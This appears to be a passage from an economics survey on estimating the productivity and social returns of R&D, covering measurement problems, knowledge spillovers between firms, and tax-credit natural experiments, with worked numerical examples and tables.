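Unlike a fixed effect, a control function allows productivity to change over time and retains more of the differences between firms. However, it assumes that productivity is the only unobserved influence on investment, though investment also depends on taxes, interest rates and expected demand. When Griliches applied the method to a larger sample that included firms without complete records, the R&D elasticity rose from 0.04 with OLS to 0.08. He concluded that R&D had a significant effect, but the elasticity could be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.08. For a firm whose R&D capital is a fifth of its output, this range implies a gross return of 15 to 40%, or a net return of 0 to 25% if the capital depreciates by 15% a year.

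Doraszelski and Jaumandreu (2013), in *R&D and Productivity: Estimating Endogenous Productivity*, made R&D part of the process that determines productivity:

productivity this year = g(productivity last year, R&D last year) + surprise

The function g can take almost any smooth shape, so the effect of R&D may depend on how productive the firm already is. The surprise includes luck in research, and its effects persist. Two firms that always spend the same on R&D can therefore come to differ in productivity, which cannot happen in a model where the R&D stock determines knowledge exactly.

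Doraszelski and Jaumandreu inferred each firm's productivity from its employment. Suppose labour has an elasticity of 0.6 and firms hire until another worker's output just covers the wage. A firm that is 10% more productive will then employ 27% more people than a competitor with the same capital, wages and prices (1.1 raised to the power 1/0.4 is 1.27), so an economist who observes the extra 27% can work back to the 10%. But a wage 9% lower would also raise employment by 27%, so the method needs data on each firm's wages and prices. Doraszelski and Jaumandreu had these data from a survey of 1,870 Spanish manufacturers in the 1990s.

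When a regression controls for last year's productivity, the estimated effect of R&D comes from comparing firms that were equally productive that year but had different research budgets. This removes the bias from prospects already reflected in that productivity. The estimate will still be too high if firms raise their budgets because they foresee successes that have not yet affected productivity.

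Surprises accounted for 25 to 75% of the variance in productivity, depending on the industry. On average, 10% more R&D raised the next year's output by about 0.15%. The typical firm with R&D carried forward only 33 to 72% of its productivity from one year to the next, depending on the industry, compared with the 85% implied by the usual depreciation rate. Much of firms' R&D spending therefore went to maintaining their existing productivity. The net return averaged around 40% and ranged from about 10 to 65% across industries. The standard return regression gave an imprecise estimate of about 80% on the same data.

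The 40% return is more believable than 80%, but it depends on several choices. Doraszelski and Jaumandreu excluded up to 30% of observations because of their extreme returns. The method is sensitive to errors in wages and prices. When they inferred productivity from purchases of materials instead of employment, the model failed statistical tests in several industries. Firms may also spend more on improving productivity than they report as R&D, which would make the return look too high.

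The study also exposed a problem with a popular shortcut, in which researchers estimate productivity with a control function that ignores R&D and then regress the result on R&D. In the transport equipment industry, this approach made firms with and without R&D look almost equally productive. When the model included R&D from the start, expected productivity was 7% higher for small firms with R&D than for small firms without it. The difference for large firms was 4%.

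### Measurement error

R&D figures contain errors because accountants classify costs differently, price indices are imperfect, and a year's spending may belong to research that affects output much later. Random errors of this kind bias the estimated elasticity towards zero, because some of the movement in measured R&D has no effect on output:

estimated elasticity = true elasticity × (1 − variance of the error / variance of measured R&D)

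The same error biases estimates far more when economists compare a firm with itself over time. In the sample of 121 firms that Pakes and Griliches used, the logarithm of R&D had a variance of 1.72, but only 4% of this, or about 0.069, was within firms. Suppose yearly errors add 0.02 to the variance, which corresponds to a typical mistake of about 14% in a firm's R&D. In a cross-section, the estimate is too low by 0.02/1.72, or about 1%. A fixed effect removes the large permanent differences between firms but leaves the yearly errors, so the within-firm estimate is too low by 0.02/0.069, or 29%. If the true elasticity is 0.6, the two estimates will be 0.59 and 0.43.

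Measurement error is therefore a plausible explanation when a within-firm coefficient is small and insignificant. But the coefficient could also fall because the fixed effects have removed an upward bias from better management. Economists can compare changes over different lengths of time to tell the two explanations apart.

Suppose true R&D follows a random walk whose yearly change has a variance of 0.04, and each year's figure has an independent error with a variance of 0.01. The measured change between any two years contains two errors, with a combined variance of 0.02. Over one year, the errors make up 0.02/0.06 of the measured variance, so the estimate is a third too low. Over five years, the variance of the true change grows to 0.20 while that of the errors stays at 0.02, so the estimate is only 9% too low. If the true elasticity is 0.6, the estimates are 0.40 and 0.55. Since the economist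 knows both estimates and both measured variances, she can solve the two versions of the formula for the error variance and the true elasticity.

*Errors in Variables in Panel Data* (Griliches and Hausman, 1984) showed that comparing estimates from short and long changes in panel data can often correct for measurement error without an outside instrument. *Consistent Estimation of Linear Panel Data Models with Measurement Error* (Meijer, Spierdijk and Wansbeek, 2015) derived GMM estimators for the same purpose. These corrections need assumptions about how errors in different years are related. The comparison of short and long changes also assumes that R&D has the same effect over both periods. If research takes several years to have its full effect, the estimate from five-year changes would be higher than the estimate from shorter ones even without measurement error.

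Longer periods have given mixed results. According to Hall and colleagues, French data gave more significant elasticities over long periods than over single years, but not more significant returns. In *R&D and productivity growth*, Bartelsman, van Leeuwen and colleagues (1996) estimated an elasticity of value added of 0.18 for Dutch manufacturers over four-year periods, more than double their cross-section estimates. But the regression errors varied more for some firms than others, and the elasticity fell to 0.07 after they reweighted the data to allow for this.

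### Double counting

If an economist wants to measure the total effect of research, counting researchers and laboratory equipment both as ordinary inputs and as part of the R&D stock biases the estimated R&D elasticity downwards.

Suppose two firms have the same physical capital and 90 production workers each. Firm A has 10 researchers, while firm B has 30 and three times as much R&D capital. If the true elasticity of output with respect to R&D capital is 0.1, B produces 11.6% more than A (3 to the power 0.1 is 1.116). But B also has 120 employees to A's 100. With a labour elasticity of 0.6, the 20 extra employees would raise output by 11.6% even if they did no research, so the labour term accounts for the whole difference and the estimated elasticity of R&D is zero.

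Economists usually read a positive uncorrected estimate as an "excess" return. According to Hall and colleagues, Mark Schankerman showed in 1981 that this interpretation is not always correct, because the result depends on how the counting errors are correlated with R&D. Schankerman also pointed out that accountants normally treat R&D as a current expense, so buying more laboratory materials lowers measured value added. This can bias the estimate in either direction, depending on how R&D intensity changes over time.

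Economists can correct both problems if they know what the R&D budget paid for. Cunéo and Mairesse made the corrections for French firms in 1984 and found that the uncorrected elasticity was much too low in comparisons between firms, but not within firms. This may be because a firm's research staff changes little from year to year, so its fixed effect absorbs most of the double counting. Later studies of French, German and American firms found a bias in both comparisons.

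Bartelsman and colleagues removed research staff and materials from the ordinary inputs of Dutch firms, and added research materials back to value added. They could not correct for laboratory equipment, which accounted for about a tenth of R&D spending. The cross-section elasticities of value added roughly doubled:

| Year | Before correction (standard error) | After correction (standard error) |
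|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 0.041 (0.018) | 0.068 (0.017) |
| 1989 | 0.026 (0.018) | 0.059 (0.017) |
| 1993 | 0.035 (0.026) | 0.076 (0.025) |

Differences in the quality of labour have the opposite effect. Firms that do a lot of research tend to employ better-qualified people throughout the business. If labour is measured by the number of workers, the estimated R&D elasticity includes the effect of those qualifications on output. For French firms, entering workers with different qualifications separately halved the cross-section R&D elasticity. Correcting only for double counting may therefore leave the estimate too high.

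### Selection, mergers and outliers

Many studies include only firms that report R&D. If firms do research only when they expect it to pay, the estimated return will be higher than other firms could earn. To check this, several French studies assigned a stock of knowledge to firms that reported no R&D. They found broadly similar returns for firms with and without reported R&D, although the Norwegian economist Tor Jakob Klette found that firms without R&D were less productive. Later models add an equation for the decision to do research.

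Firms that disappear from the data can also bias the estimates. Griliches and Haim Regev found that Israeli firms tended to have unusually low productivity before they closed, a pattern they called "the shadow of death". If small firms close after a bad year while large ones survive, the small firms that remain will be unusually productive, and the estimated effect of capital will be too low. This bias was less of a problem in Griliches's American data, because successful research firms often disappeared when another company bought them. The OLS estimate of the R&D elasticity was 0.034 for firms with complete records and 0.038 for the full sample.

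Selection mattered more in the Netherlands, where firms with low R&D intensity were more likely to drop out of the survey. When Bartelsman and colleagues corrected for this, the estimated gross return to R&D rose from 3% to 12% using gross output, and from 19% to 31% using value added. The corrected figures have standard errors of 6 and 8 percentage points, so the size of the bias is uncertain.

A few unusual firms can also determine the result. Dropping merged firms sharply lowered within-firm elasticities for Griliches and Mairesse, and Hall and colleagues report that it does so in large samples too. In a study by Frank Lichtenberg and Donald Siegel, the estimated return on R&D fell by 3.8% when they discarded the most influential observations, but by 29.5% when they used a method that gives extreme observations less weight. Data from merged and extreme firms are not necessarily errors,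 since a few great successes may account for much of the return to research. Researchers should therefore report estimates with and without these firms.

This problem also affects national totals. Five multinationals carried out 60 to 70% of Dutch manufacturing R&D in these years, although much of their production was abroad. If one of them moved a laboratory to another country, Dutch R&D would fall sharply with little effect on Dutch output. Bartelsman and colleagues think this helps explain why an earlier study of Dutch aggregate data found a negative return.

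### Sales are not output

Because most studies measure output as sales divided by an industry price index, the R&D elasticity mixes effects on productivity and on demand. Klette and Griliches analysed the resulting bias in 1996. If demand falls by e% when a firm raises its price by 1%, then

measured R&D elasticity = γ × (1 − 1/e) + ψ/e

where γ is the effect of R&D capital on productivity and ψ is its effect on demand. The measured elasticity is too high as an estimate of γ if R&D raises demand by more than it raises productivity, and too low in the opposite case. (Griliches's 1998 essay gives the directions the other way round, but this is what its formula implies.)

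Labour and physical capital affect only production, and the firm must cut its price to sell the extra output, so a regression using sales always underestimates their elasticities, multiplying the true values by 1 − 1/e. With e = 4, a firm that gets 11% more output from 10% more of every input would appear to get only about 8% more. The bias therefore often makes returns to scale look decreasing. The distortion could be greater for the Spanish firms, for which Doraszelski and Jaumandreu estimated e at around 2, because using sales would then halve the elasticities of labour and capital.

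Klette and Griliches corrected for the bias by adding the industry's total sales to the regression. In their model, the coefficient on industry sales is 1/e. If that coefficient is 0.25, then e is 4, and dividing the measured elasticities of labour and capital by 0.75 gives the true elasticities. This correction cannot separate R&D's effect on productivity from its effect on demand. Separating them requires price data for individual firms.

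Industry price indices also miss much of the improvement in products. Lichtenberg and Griliches (1986), in *Errors of Measurement in Output Deflators*, estimated that the American producer price index captured less than half of quality change, and that productivity growth calculated from it was therefore 43% too low. If the missed improvements are mostly in industries that do a lot of research, the estimated return to R&D will also be too low.

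Computers show how much this can matter. Until 1986, the American national accounts treated computer prices as unchanged. Officials then introduced an index that allowed for better performance and fell by about 15% or more a year, and applied it back to 1972. The industry returns with and without computers, mentioned earlier, come from Griliches (1994), in *Productivity, R&D, and the Data Constraint*, which covers 143 industries and also gives estimates for other periods:

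| Period | All industries | Without computers |
|---|---|---|
| 1958–73 | 33.2% | 31.7% |
| 1973–89 | 35.7% | 13.4% |
| 1978–89 | 30.0% | 11.5% |
| 1978–89, after price corrections | 46.1% | 34.8% |

An economist might have dropped computers as an outlier and concluded that research had become much less productive. Griliches instead corrected prices in related industries. He gave semiconductors an index similar to that for computers, and applied the computer index to the components that computer makers bought, which lowered their measured productivity growth. He also raised productivity growth in drugs, because the official index missed the price cuts that came with generic versions. The return without computers then tripled, from 11.5% to 34.8%. (Hall and colleagues set the 34.8% beside the 13.4%, but that figure covers a longer period.)

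Griliches corrected only a few industries, so 34.8% is not a definitive estimate of the return. But the apparent decline in returns could easily have come from the price indices. In a panel of firms, a separate constant for each industry in each year removes errors that affect the whole industry, but it can't correct for one firm improving its products faster than its competitors.

### Why better estimators cannot solve everything

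R&D budgets change slowly, which kept economists from determining the lag between research and patents and is also a problem for productivity regressions. In the American data that Hall and colleagues describe, the variance of R&D growth rates within firms is only about 4% of the variance of R&D levels.

Suppose an economist wants separate elasticities for this year's R&D and last year's, which have a correlation of 0.99. Including both years in the regression makes each coefficient's standard error about seven times as large as including only one (1/√(1 − 0.99²) is 7.1). A standard error of 0.01 with one year becomes 0.07 with both, almost as large as the typical elasticity of 0.08. Restoring the original precision would take about 50 times as many firms. The sum of the two coefficients will still have a standard error of about 0.01, so the economist can estimate the combined effect of R&D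 fairly precisely, but not how much of it comes from each year's R&D. Hall and colleagues call adding more than one R&D variable of this kind "a futile exercise".

The remedies for simultaneity and measurement error are also limited because R&D budgets change so little within firms. Errors can swamp these small changes, and past budgets predict them too poorly to be strong instruments. More elaborate estimators can use the available information more efficiently, but to get more variation in R&D, economists need outside events that cause some firms to change their research budgets sharply.

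### Symptoms and likely causes

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The end-of-year R&D stock has a larger effect than the start-of-year stock | Simultaneity | Use the start-of-year stock or a control function |
| The within-firm elasticity is much lower than the cross-section one | Measurement error, or fixed effects removing a real bias | Compare one-year and five-year changes |
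| Difference GMM has very large standard errors | Past R&D levels barely predict changes | Find an outside source of variation |
| System GMM and OLS agree | Little simultaneity, or instruments with the same bias | Test the instruments, and don't treat agreement as proof |
| R&D has no effect when employment includes researchers | Double counting | Remove R&D staff, materials and equipment from other inputs |
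| The result depends on a few firms | Mergers, outliers or rare successes | Report estimates with and without them |
| Firms appear to have decreasing returns to scale | Sales used as output, or measurement error | Use firm-level prices, or add industry sales |
| The result depends on one industry | Price indices that treat quality differently | Correct prices in the other industries |
| R&D in neighbouring years has large effects of opposite sign | R&D changes too slowly to separate the years | Report only the combined effect |

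## Measuring knowledge spillovers between firms

A regression of a firm's output on its own R&D cannot show what that research does for other firms, so it cannot give the social return. To estimate the effect on others, economists add a term to the production function:

Y = A L^α C^β K^γ S^φ

Here S is the spillover pool, the R&D of other firms that this firm might learn from, and φ is the elasticity of output with respect to the pool. If φ is 0.2 and the pool grows by 10%, the firm produces about 2% more without spending any more itself. Economists have to decide whose research belongs in the pool and rule out other reasons why firms in the same field prosper together.

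### Knowledge or cheap inputs?

Hall and colleagues distinguish knowledge spillovers from "pecuniary" ones, which reach other firms through prices. Suppose a chipmaker develops a chip that is worth $100 more to computer makers than the old one, but can charge only $40 more because of competition. A computer maker gains $60 per chip without learning anything, so the gain is a pecuniary spillover, though it is still part of the social return to the chipmaker's research.

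Researchers can rarely separate knowledge spillovers from price gains in the data. If the price index for chips misses an improvement in quality, official statistics will record part of that improvement as higher productivity among computer makers. Their productivity then rises with chipmakers' R&D, just as it would if their engineers had learned from chipmakers' patents. Weighting other firms' R&D by how similar their research is to the firm's own, rather than by how much the firm buys from them, should reduce the share of price gains in the estimate. But some will remain, because chipmakers and computer makers do similar research and also trade with each other.

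### Jaffe's measure of proximity

In 1986 Adam Jaffe proposed weighting each firm's R&D by its technological proximity, a number from 0 to 1 for how similar two firms' fields of research are. The pool for firm i is then

S(i) = sum over all other firms j of P(i, j) × K(j)

where K(j) is firm j's R&D capital stock and P(i, j) is the proximity of the two firms. Jaffe calculated proximity from the share of each firm's patents in each technological field. Suppose firm A has patent shares of (0.8, 0.2, 0) in three fields and firm B has (0.4, 0.4, 0.2):

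1. Multiply the shares field by field and add them up: 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.40.
2. Find the length of each list of shares, the square root of the sum of squares. This is √0.68 = 0.825 for A and √0.36 = 0.6 for B.
3. Divide the first result by the product of the lengths: 0.40/(0.825 × 0.6) = 0.81.

Two firms with identical shares have a proximity of 1, and two with no field in common have a proximity of 0. Proximity depends on how the firms' patents are spread across fields, not on how many they have. If B has an R&D stock of $500 million, it adds $405 million to A's pool. A firm with a stock of $1 billion but a proximity of 0.2 adds only $200 million.

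Jaffe applied the measure to 432 American firms in the 1970s. Firms whose technological neighbours did more research got more patents from their own R&D. The estimates implied that if every firm raised its R&D by 10%, total patents would rise by about 20%, with more than half of the increase due to spillovers. Neighbours' research also raised the return to a firm's own R&D in profits and market value, but it lowered both for firms that did little R&D themselves. One explanation is that a firm needs its own researchers to use other firms' discoveries, but competitors' better products hurt it whether or not it does research.

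The measure treats all fields as equally unrelated. A firm that patents only computer input devices and one that patents only processors have a proximity of zero, although their engineers could learn from each other. *Identifying technology spillovers and product market rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) introduced the Mahalanobis measure, an extension that gives partial credit for related fields. It treats two fields as related if the same firms often patent in both. If the calculated relatedness of input devices and processors is 0.5, the two specialised firms have a proximity of 0.5 instead of zero.

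Other economists have measured the links between firms differently. Lychagin and others added geographical distance in 2016 and found that it mattered separately from technology. Elena Manresa uses panel data to estimate which firms' R&D affects which others, rather than fixing the links in advance.

### When a shared opportunity looks like a spillover

The main difficulty with all these measures is that firms in the same field have the same opportunities. Suppose a scientific discovery makes research in optics more productive. Every optics firm spends 20% more on R&D and gets 30% more patents, and none of them learns anything from the others. If the elasticity of patents with respect to a firm's own R&D is 0.5, the extra spending explains an increase of about 10%, which leaves another 19% to explain. Each firm's spillover pool has also grown by 20%, so the regression attributes the 19% to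 the pool and gives a spillover elasticity of 0.94, although the true value is zero.

Jaffe knew about this problem and gave each of 21 groups of technologically similar firms its own constant to represent the opportunities in its field. These constants remove differences between broad fields but not between narrower fields within a group. Jaffe's implied spillover elasticity, slightly above 1, is close to what the imaginary discovery would produce, so it is probably too high.

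Constants for each firm and each year don't solve the problem, because the discovery is a change that affects only one field. A constant for each field in each year would absorb the discovery's effect, but it would also absorb most of the variation that could reveal a spillover, because firms in the same field have nearly the same pool. Using last year's pool doesn't help much either, because opportunities last for years.

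### Do inventors learn from people nearby?

Patent citations offer more direct evidence, because a citation connects a particular invention to an earlier one. Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson (1993), in *Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers as Evidenced by Patent Citations*, used them to test whether knowledge travels more easily over short distances. Inventors might cite local patents simply because their industry is concentrated there, so the test needed a comparison group:

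1. Take a set of American patents from universities and companies.
2. Find all the later patents that cite them, leaving out those with the same owner as the original.
3. Match each citing patent to a control, a patent from the same technology class with nearly the same application date that does not cite the original.
4. Compare how often the citing patents and the controls come from the same place as the original.

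Among citations to university patents from 1980, 6.9% came from the same metropolitan area, compared with 1.1% of the controls. For patents from large companies, the figures were 8.8% and 3.6%. Citing patents were also more likely than controls to come from the same state and the same country. The effect faded as the original patents aged, as one would expect if knowledge starts locally and gradually spreads.

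Peter Thompson and Melanie Fox-Kean objected in 2005 that the technology classes were too broad. Suppose a class contains both cancer drugs and skin creams, and Boston produces 30% of the cancer drug patents but only 10% of all patents in the class. A later cancer patent that cites a Boston cancer patent has a 30% chance of coming from Boston even if no knowledge spreads locally. Its control, drawn from the whole class, has only a 10% chance because it may well be a skin cream patent. Comparing the two would indicate strong local spillovers where none exist.

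Thompson and Fox-Kean therefore chose controls from much narrower patent subclasses. With their strictest matching, citing patents were no longer significantly more likely than controls to come from the same state or metropolitan area as the cited patent, although they were still more likely to come from the same country.

In a reply, Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Rebecca Henderson argued that a narrower subclass is not automatically a better measure of technological similarity. Strict matching also discards every citing patent for which no control exists, and the patents that remain may be unusual. Finally, if cancer laboratories moved to Boston to learn from one another, a control that removes the effect of their concentration also removes part of the effect of spillovers.

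Later evidence mostly favours local spillovers. In 2014, Yasusada Murata and others measured distances between inventors instead of counting matches within state or city borders, and found localisation even with fine-grained controls. *Knowledge spillovers and patent citations* repeated the matching design for patents granted in 1976, 1986, 1996 and 2006, following each group for ten years and using several measures of technological similarity. It found significant local effects that had grown since the 1980s.

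Thompson's 2006 study also avoided the need to choose control patents. It compared the citations that inventors add with those that patent examiners add, which reflect the technology of the invention but not what the inventor knew. Inventors' citations were about 25% more likely than examiners' to match the citing patent's state or metropolitan area. Both kinds of citation appear in the same patents, so an industry's geographic concentration can't easily explain the difference.

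Citations show where knowledge goes but don't measure its value, and they miss anything an inventor learns from a former colleague but doesn't cite. To estimate a social return, economists still need to relate R&D to output.

### Technological neighbours and market rivals

Research by other firms can also hurt a firm. If a competitor develops a better drug, the firm loses sales even if it learns something from the competitor's patents. A spillover pool that doesn't separate the two effects measures only the net effect. The distinction matters for policy because there could be too much R&D if its main effect were to take sales from rivals.

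Bloom and colleagues separated the effects by measuring two kinds of proximity. They calculated technological proximity from patents, as Jaffe had, and applied the same formula to each firm's shares of sales across industries to calculate product-market proximity. Weighting other firms' R&D by each measure gives two separate pools. Their effects can be distinguished because many pairs of firms are close in only one respect. IBM and Intel, for instance, did similar research but sold different products, while IBM and Apple were close in both respects.

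The model predicts that research by technological neighbours should raise a firm's patents, productivity and market value. Research by product-market rivals should lower the firm's market value, because it takes customers away, but should have no direct effect on productivity.

To deal with shared opportunities, Bloom and colleagues used changes in American tax credits for R&D as instruments. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, later extended the study to 2015 with a similar approach. It works as follows:

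1. Calculate the tax price of research in each state, (1 − credits − taxes)/(1 − taxes), where credits and taxes are the combined state and federal rates. With a tax rate of 25% and no credit, the price is 1. A 5% credit lowers it to 0.70/0.75 = 0.93.
2. Estimate where each firm does its research from the addresses of the inventors on its patents. If half of a firm's inventors live in the state with the credit, the firm's tax price falls by about 3%.
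3. For each firm, add up the tax prices of all other firms, weighted by proximity. Do this separately for technology and for product markets.
4. Use these sums as instruments for the two pools, and the firm's own tax price as an instrument for its own R&D.

Suppose California introduces an R&D tax credit and a firm with laboratories there expands its research. If a firm in Ohio that works on similar technologies then becomes more productive, a scientific discovery is unlikely to explain both changes, because it would not have caused California to change its tax law.

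The original study covered about 700 listed American firms from 1981 to 2001, while the update covered 1,985 firms and included many smaller ones. Elasticities with respect to the two pools were as follows, with standard errors in brackets:

| Outcome | Pool | Original study | Update | Update with tax instruments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market value | Technology | 0.381 (0.113) | 0.324 (0.040) | 0.102 (0.056) |
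| | Product market | −0.083 (0.032) | −0.086 (0.013) | −0.085 (0.023) |
| Citation-weighted patents | Technology | 0.417 (0.056) | 0.284 (0.043) | 0.269 (0.044) |
| | Product market | 0.043 (0.026) | −0.079 (0.023) | −0.087 (0.023) |
| Productivity | Technology | 0.191 (0.046) | 0.236 (0.021) | 0.287 (0.027) |
| | Product market | −0.005 (0.011) | −0.010 (0.007) | −0.010 (0.011) |

Most of the signs are as predicted, but in the update rivals' research lowers patenting. Lucking and colleagues suggest that competition reduces the benefit of a patent and so makes firms less likely to patent their inventions. If so, the drop in patenting need not mean that firms are inventing less.

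Using tax instruments cuts the estimated effect of technological neighbours' R&D on market value by two-thirds. Lucking and colleagues think the uncorrected estimate may be too high because good news for a technology raises share prices and leads all the firms that use it to do more research. The dot-com boom fits this explanation. In 1995–2004, the estimated spillovers to market value were 48% larger than in the late 1980s, while spillovers to productivity hardly changed. Studies that measure spillovers from share prices without such a correction are therefore suspect.

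The productivity estimate did not fall with tax credits as instruments, so there is no sign that shared opportunities had inflated it. But the credits may be imperfect instruments. States may introduce them when their high-technology industries are already growing. Credits could also raise scientists' wages everywhere, as Goolsbee found for government research spending. Higher wages would hurt other firms and make the spillover look too small.

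The pool's elasticity of 0.236 is much higher than the 0.015 that Lucking and colleagues estimated for a firm's own R&D, but the pool is also far larger than any one firm's stock. At the sample averages, another $1 million of a firm's own R&D capital adds about $60,000 to its yearly sales, while the same increase at another firm with identical research fields adds about $10,000. Spillovers are large in total because many firms receive them at once.

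Payments for knowledge could in principle distort these results. If one firm pays full value to license another's invention, knowledge has moved between them without any spillover. Patent counts do not reflect such payments, but Lucking and colleagues point out that a firm's market value does, so only the benefit above the price raises that value.

### From elasticities to social returns

If every firm raises its R&D capital by 1%, each firm gains from its own research and from a pool that is also 1% larger. Business stealing cancels out, since one firm's lost sales are another's gain. When all firms are alike, the gross social return is therefore

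(Y/G) × (own elasticity + technology spillover elasticity)

where Y/G is the ratio of output to R&D capital. With the median ratio in the update, this is 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.231) = 57.7%. (The 0.231 comes from a regression that leaves out product-market rivals. Using 0.236 from the table would give 59%, and the estimates with tax instruments would give 70%.)

The private return leaves out the spillovers to others but includes sales taken from rivals. Lucking and colleagues infer these from the effect of rivals' R&D on market value, an elasticity of −0.086. Some of this loss comes from selling less and the rest from lower prices, and they assume half each:

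2.345 × (0.015 + 0.5 × 0.086) = 13.6%

The social return is thus about four times the private one. In the original study, the social return was 55% and the private return was 21%. *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, an earlier version of the update, described the change as an increase in the ratio from three to four. But the ratio rose because the estimated elasticity of a firm's own R&D fell, and the new sample contained different firms. When Lucking and colleagues let the elasticities vary over time within one sample, they found no clear trend. The social return was 64% in 1985 and about 60% in 2015, while the private return rose from 15% to 18%.

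The factor of four is much less certain than the existence of a gap. Only 3.5 points of the 13.6% private return come from the firm's own higher productivity, and the other 10 come from business stealing. The private return would be 3.5% and the ratio 16 if rivals' losses were entirely due to lower prices, or 24% and 2.4 if they were entirely due to lost sales. A private return of 13.6% would not cover depreciation of 15% a year, and it is below the 20 to 30% that Hall and colleagues consider likely. With a private return of 25% and the same social return, the ratio would be 2.3, close to Bloom and colleagues' more cautious summary that the social return is at least twice the private one.

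These average effects also vary between firms. Bloom and colleagues found that research by smaller firms had a lower social return, because they tend to work in technological niches where few others can use their results. This weakens one common argument for giving small firms larger R&D subsidies, although they may need help for other reasons, such as difficulty borrowing. Rivalry was strongest in pharmaceuticals, perhaps because companies often develop "me-too" drugs similar to existing ones. In the update, spillovers to productivity were about a third larger in manufacturing than elsewhere, but the difference was only weakly significant.

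Rivals' research may also lead firms to do more of their own. In the update, a 10% increase in rivals' R&D was associated with about 0.5% more R&D relative to sales. (Lucking and colleagues give 5.4%, but their elasticity of 0.054 implies 0.54%.) The estimate using tax instruments was similar but only weakly significant.

Spillovers this large should make estimated returns higher in industry data than in firm data, because an industry estimate includes the gains that one firm's research brings to others in the industry. Griliches noted in 1998 that most studies did not find this difference. Different depreciation rates could explain why. If firms and industries both have a gross return of 25%, but private knowledge depreciates by 15% a year and the industry's by 5%, the net returns are 10% for firms and 20% for industries. Business stealing would also narrow the gap, because it adds to the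 return of a single firm but cancels out across an industry. And if firms learn mainly from technological neighbours in other industries, as IBM might from Intel, industry data would miss much of the spillover.

Studies using the tax instruments compare firms whose neighbours faced different tax prices, across a whole economy and over several decades. Some later studies instead look for spillovers around particular grants or tax thresholds, where it is easier to see why one firm's neighbours received help and another's did not.

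## Using tax credits, grants and thresholds as experiments

Some government rules change the cost of research for one firm but not for a similar one. If a tax break goes only to firms with assets below £50 million, a firm with £49 million gets it and a firm with £51 million does not. Without the rule, the two would probably have behaved alike. Economists compare firms just above and below such cut-offs using a method called regression discontinuity design.

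Here is an invented example. Firms near the cut-off all spend £1 million a year on R&D and get 4 patents. A new tax break then lowers the cost of research by 10% for the firms below it. They raise their R&D to £1.25 million and get 4.6 patents, while the firms above it change nothing. R&D has risen by 25% and patents by 15%, so the elasticity of patents with respect to R&D is 15/25 = 0.6. The elasticity of R&D with respect to its cost is 25/10 = 2.5. (Strictly it is negative, but economists often drop the minus sign.)

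The elasticity of patents can still be estimated if the cut-off does not perfectly determine which firms qualify. If only half the firms below it qualify, the average effects on R&D and patents fall to 12.5% and 7.5%, but their ratio is still 0.6. The estimate is valid only if firms cannot choose their side of the cut-off and the tax break affects patents only through R&D. If firms also spend the savings on patent lawyers, the estimated elasticity will be too high. If £50,000 of the extra £250,000 is ordinary spending that firms have relabelled as research, real R&D has risen by only 20% and the true elasticity is 0.75. Relabelling therefore leads researchers to underestimate the productivity of R&D and overestimate how much the tax break increases it.

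### The user cost of R&D

To compare tax rules, economists calculate the user cost of R&D, which is the yearly cost of holding one unit of R&D capital:

user cost = (1 − A)/(1 − τ) × (r + δ)

Here τ is the tax rate on profits, A is the tax saved per pound of R&D, r is the real interest rate and δ is the depreciation rate. If r is 5% and δ is 15%, the user cost is 20p per pound of R&D when research gets only the normal tax deduction, because A then equals τ. In 2009 a small British firm could deduct £1.75 from its taxable profit for every £1 of R&D. At a tax rate of 28%, A was 0.49 and the user cost was 0.51/0.72 × 20p = 14.2p. A large firm could deduct £1.30, which gave a user cost of 17.7p.

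*Do R&D Tax Credits Work?* (2002), by Nicholas Bloom, Rachel Griffith and John Van Reenen, related the user cost of R&D to R&D spending in nine countries over 1979–97. A 10% fall in the user cost raised R&D by about 1% in the short run and by almost 10% in the long run. Country data allow other explanations, since a government may introduce a tax credit along with other policies that help research. Later studies have mostly looked for rules that treat similar firms in the same country differently.

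### The British size limit

In August 2008, Britain doubled the size limits for its more generous R&D tax relief, raising the limit on total assets from €43 million to €86 million. In *Do Tax Incentives for Research Increase Firm Innovation*, Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues (2022) compared firms just below and just above the new limit. No other programme used the €86 million limit, so another subsidy was unlikely to explain a difference between the two groups. Eligibility in 2009 depended partly on a firm's accounts for 2007, when the government had not yet announced the starting date, and there was no sign that firms clustered below €86 million in 2007.

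The main sample contained 5,744 firms with assets of €61–111 million. Only about 3% of them applied for patents, so the averages are small:

| | Yearly average, 2006–08 | Effect of being below the limit (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| R&D | £74,000 | £63,400 (£32,100) |
| Patents | 0.066 | 0.052 (0.019) |

R&D thus rose by 86% and patents by 79%. The effect on patents was still present in 2015, and highly cited patents increased too.

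The relief must have had a larger effect than the differences at the asset limit, because assets were only one eligibility test. Among firms that claimed relief, being below the limit raised the chance of qualifying as small by 35 percentage points. Dividing the differences at the limit by 0.35 gives an effect of about £180,000 of R&D and 0.15 patents a year. Both increases are slightly above 100% of the midpoint between the levels with and without the relief. The user cost of R&D was 27% lower for small firms, so the elasticities with respect to that cost are about 4.1 for R&D and 3.9 for patents.

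These are very strong responses, and the figure for R&D has a 90% confidence interval of 1.4 to 5.4. Almost all of the increase came from firms that already did R&D, and the sample contained only 259 of those. The estimate was also different in the 2016 version of the study, where Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues put the R&D elasticity at about 2.6. Irem Guceri and Li Liu compared changes in R&D before and after the same reform and found an elasticity of 1.6. When Dechezleprêtre and colleagues also made a before-and-after comparison, their estimate of the effect on patents halved. They attribute this to the recession of 2008–09, which hit smaller firms harder and so hid part of the benefit.

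### What the extra research produced

Dechezleprêtre and colleagues used the size limit as an instrument for R&D and estimated that an extra patent cost about £2.3 million of research. This implies that, at the firms' average levels before the reform, 10% more R&D would yield about 5% more patents, an elasticity of 0.5. The online appendix to the published version, *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation*, gives a range of 0.50 to 0.65.

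Dividing the two effects in the table gives an elasticity of 79/86 = 0.92, much higher than 0.5. The two estimates differ because the regression that gives 0.5 controls for firms' earlier patents but not their earlier R&D. Before the reform, firms just below the limit already spent about £63,000 a year more on R&D than firms just above it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The regression therefore compares the extra patents with an R&D gap of roughly £113,000, only about half of which came from the reform. The 0.92 is arguably the better estimate from the experiment, and the ratio of the two cost elasticities, 3.9/4.1, is almost the same.

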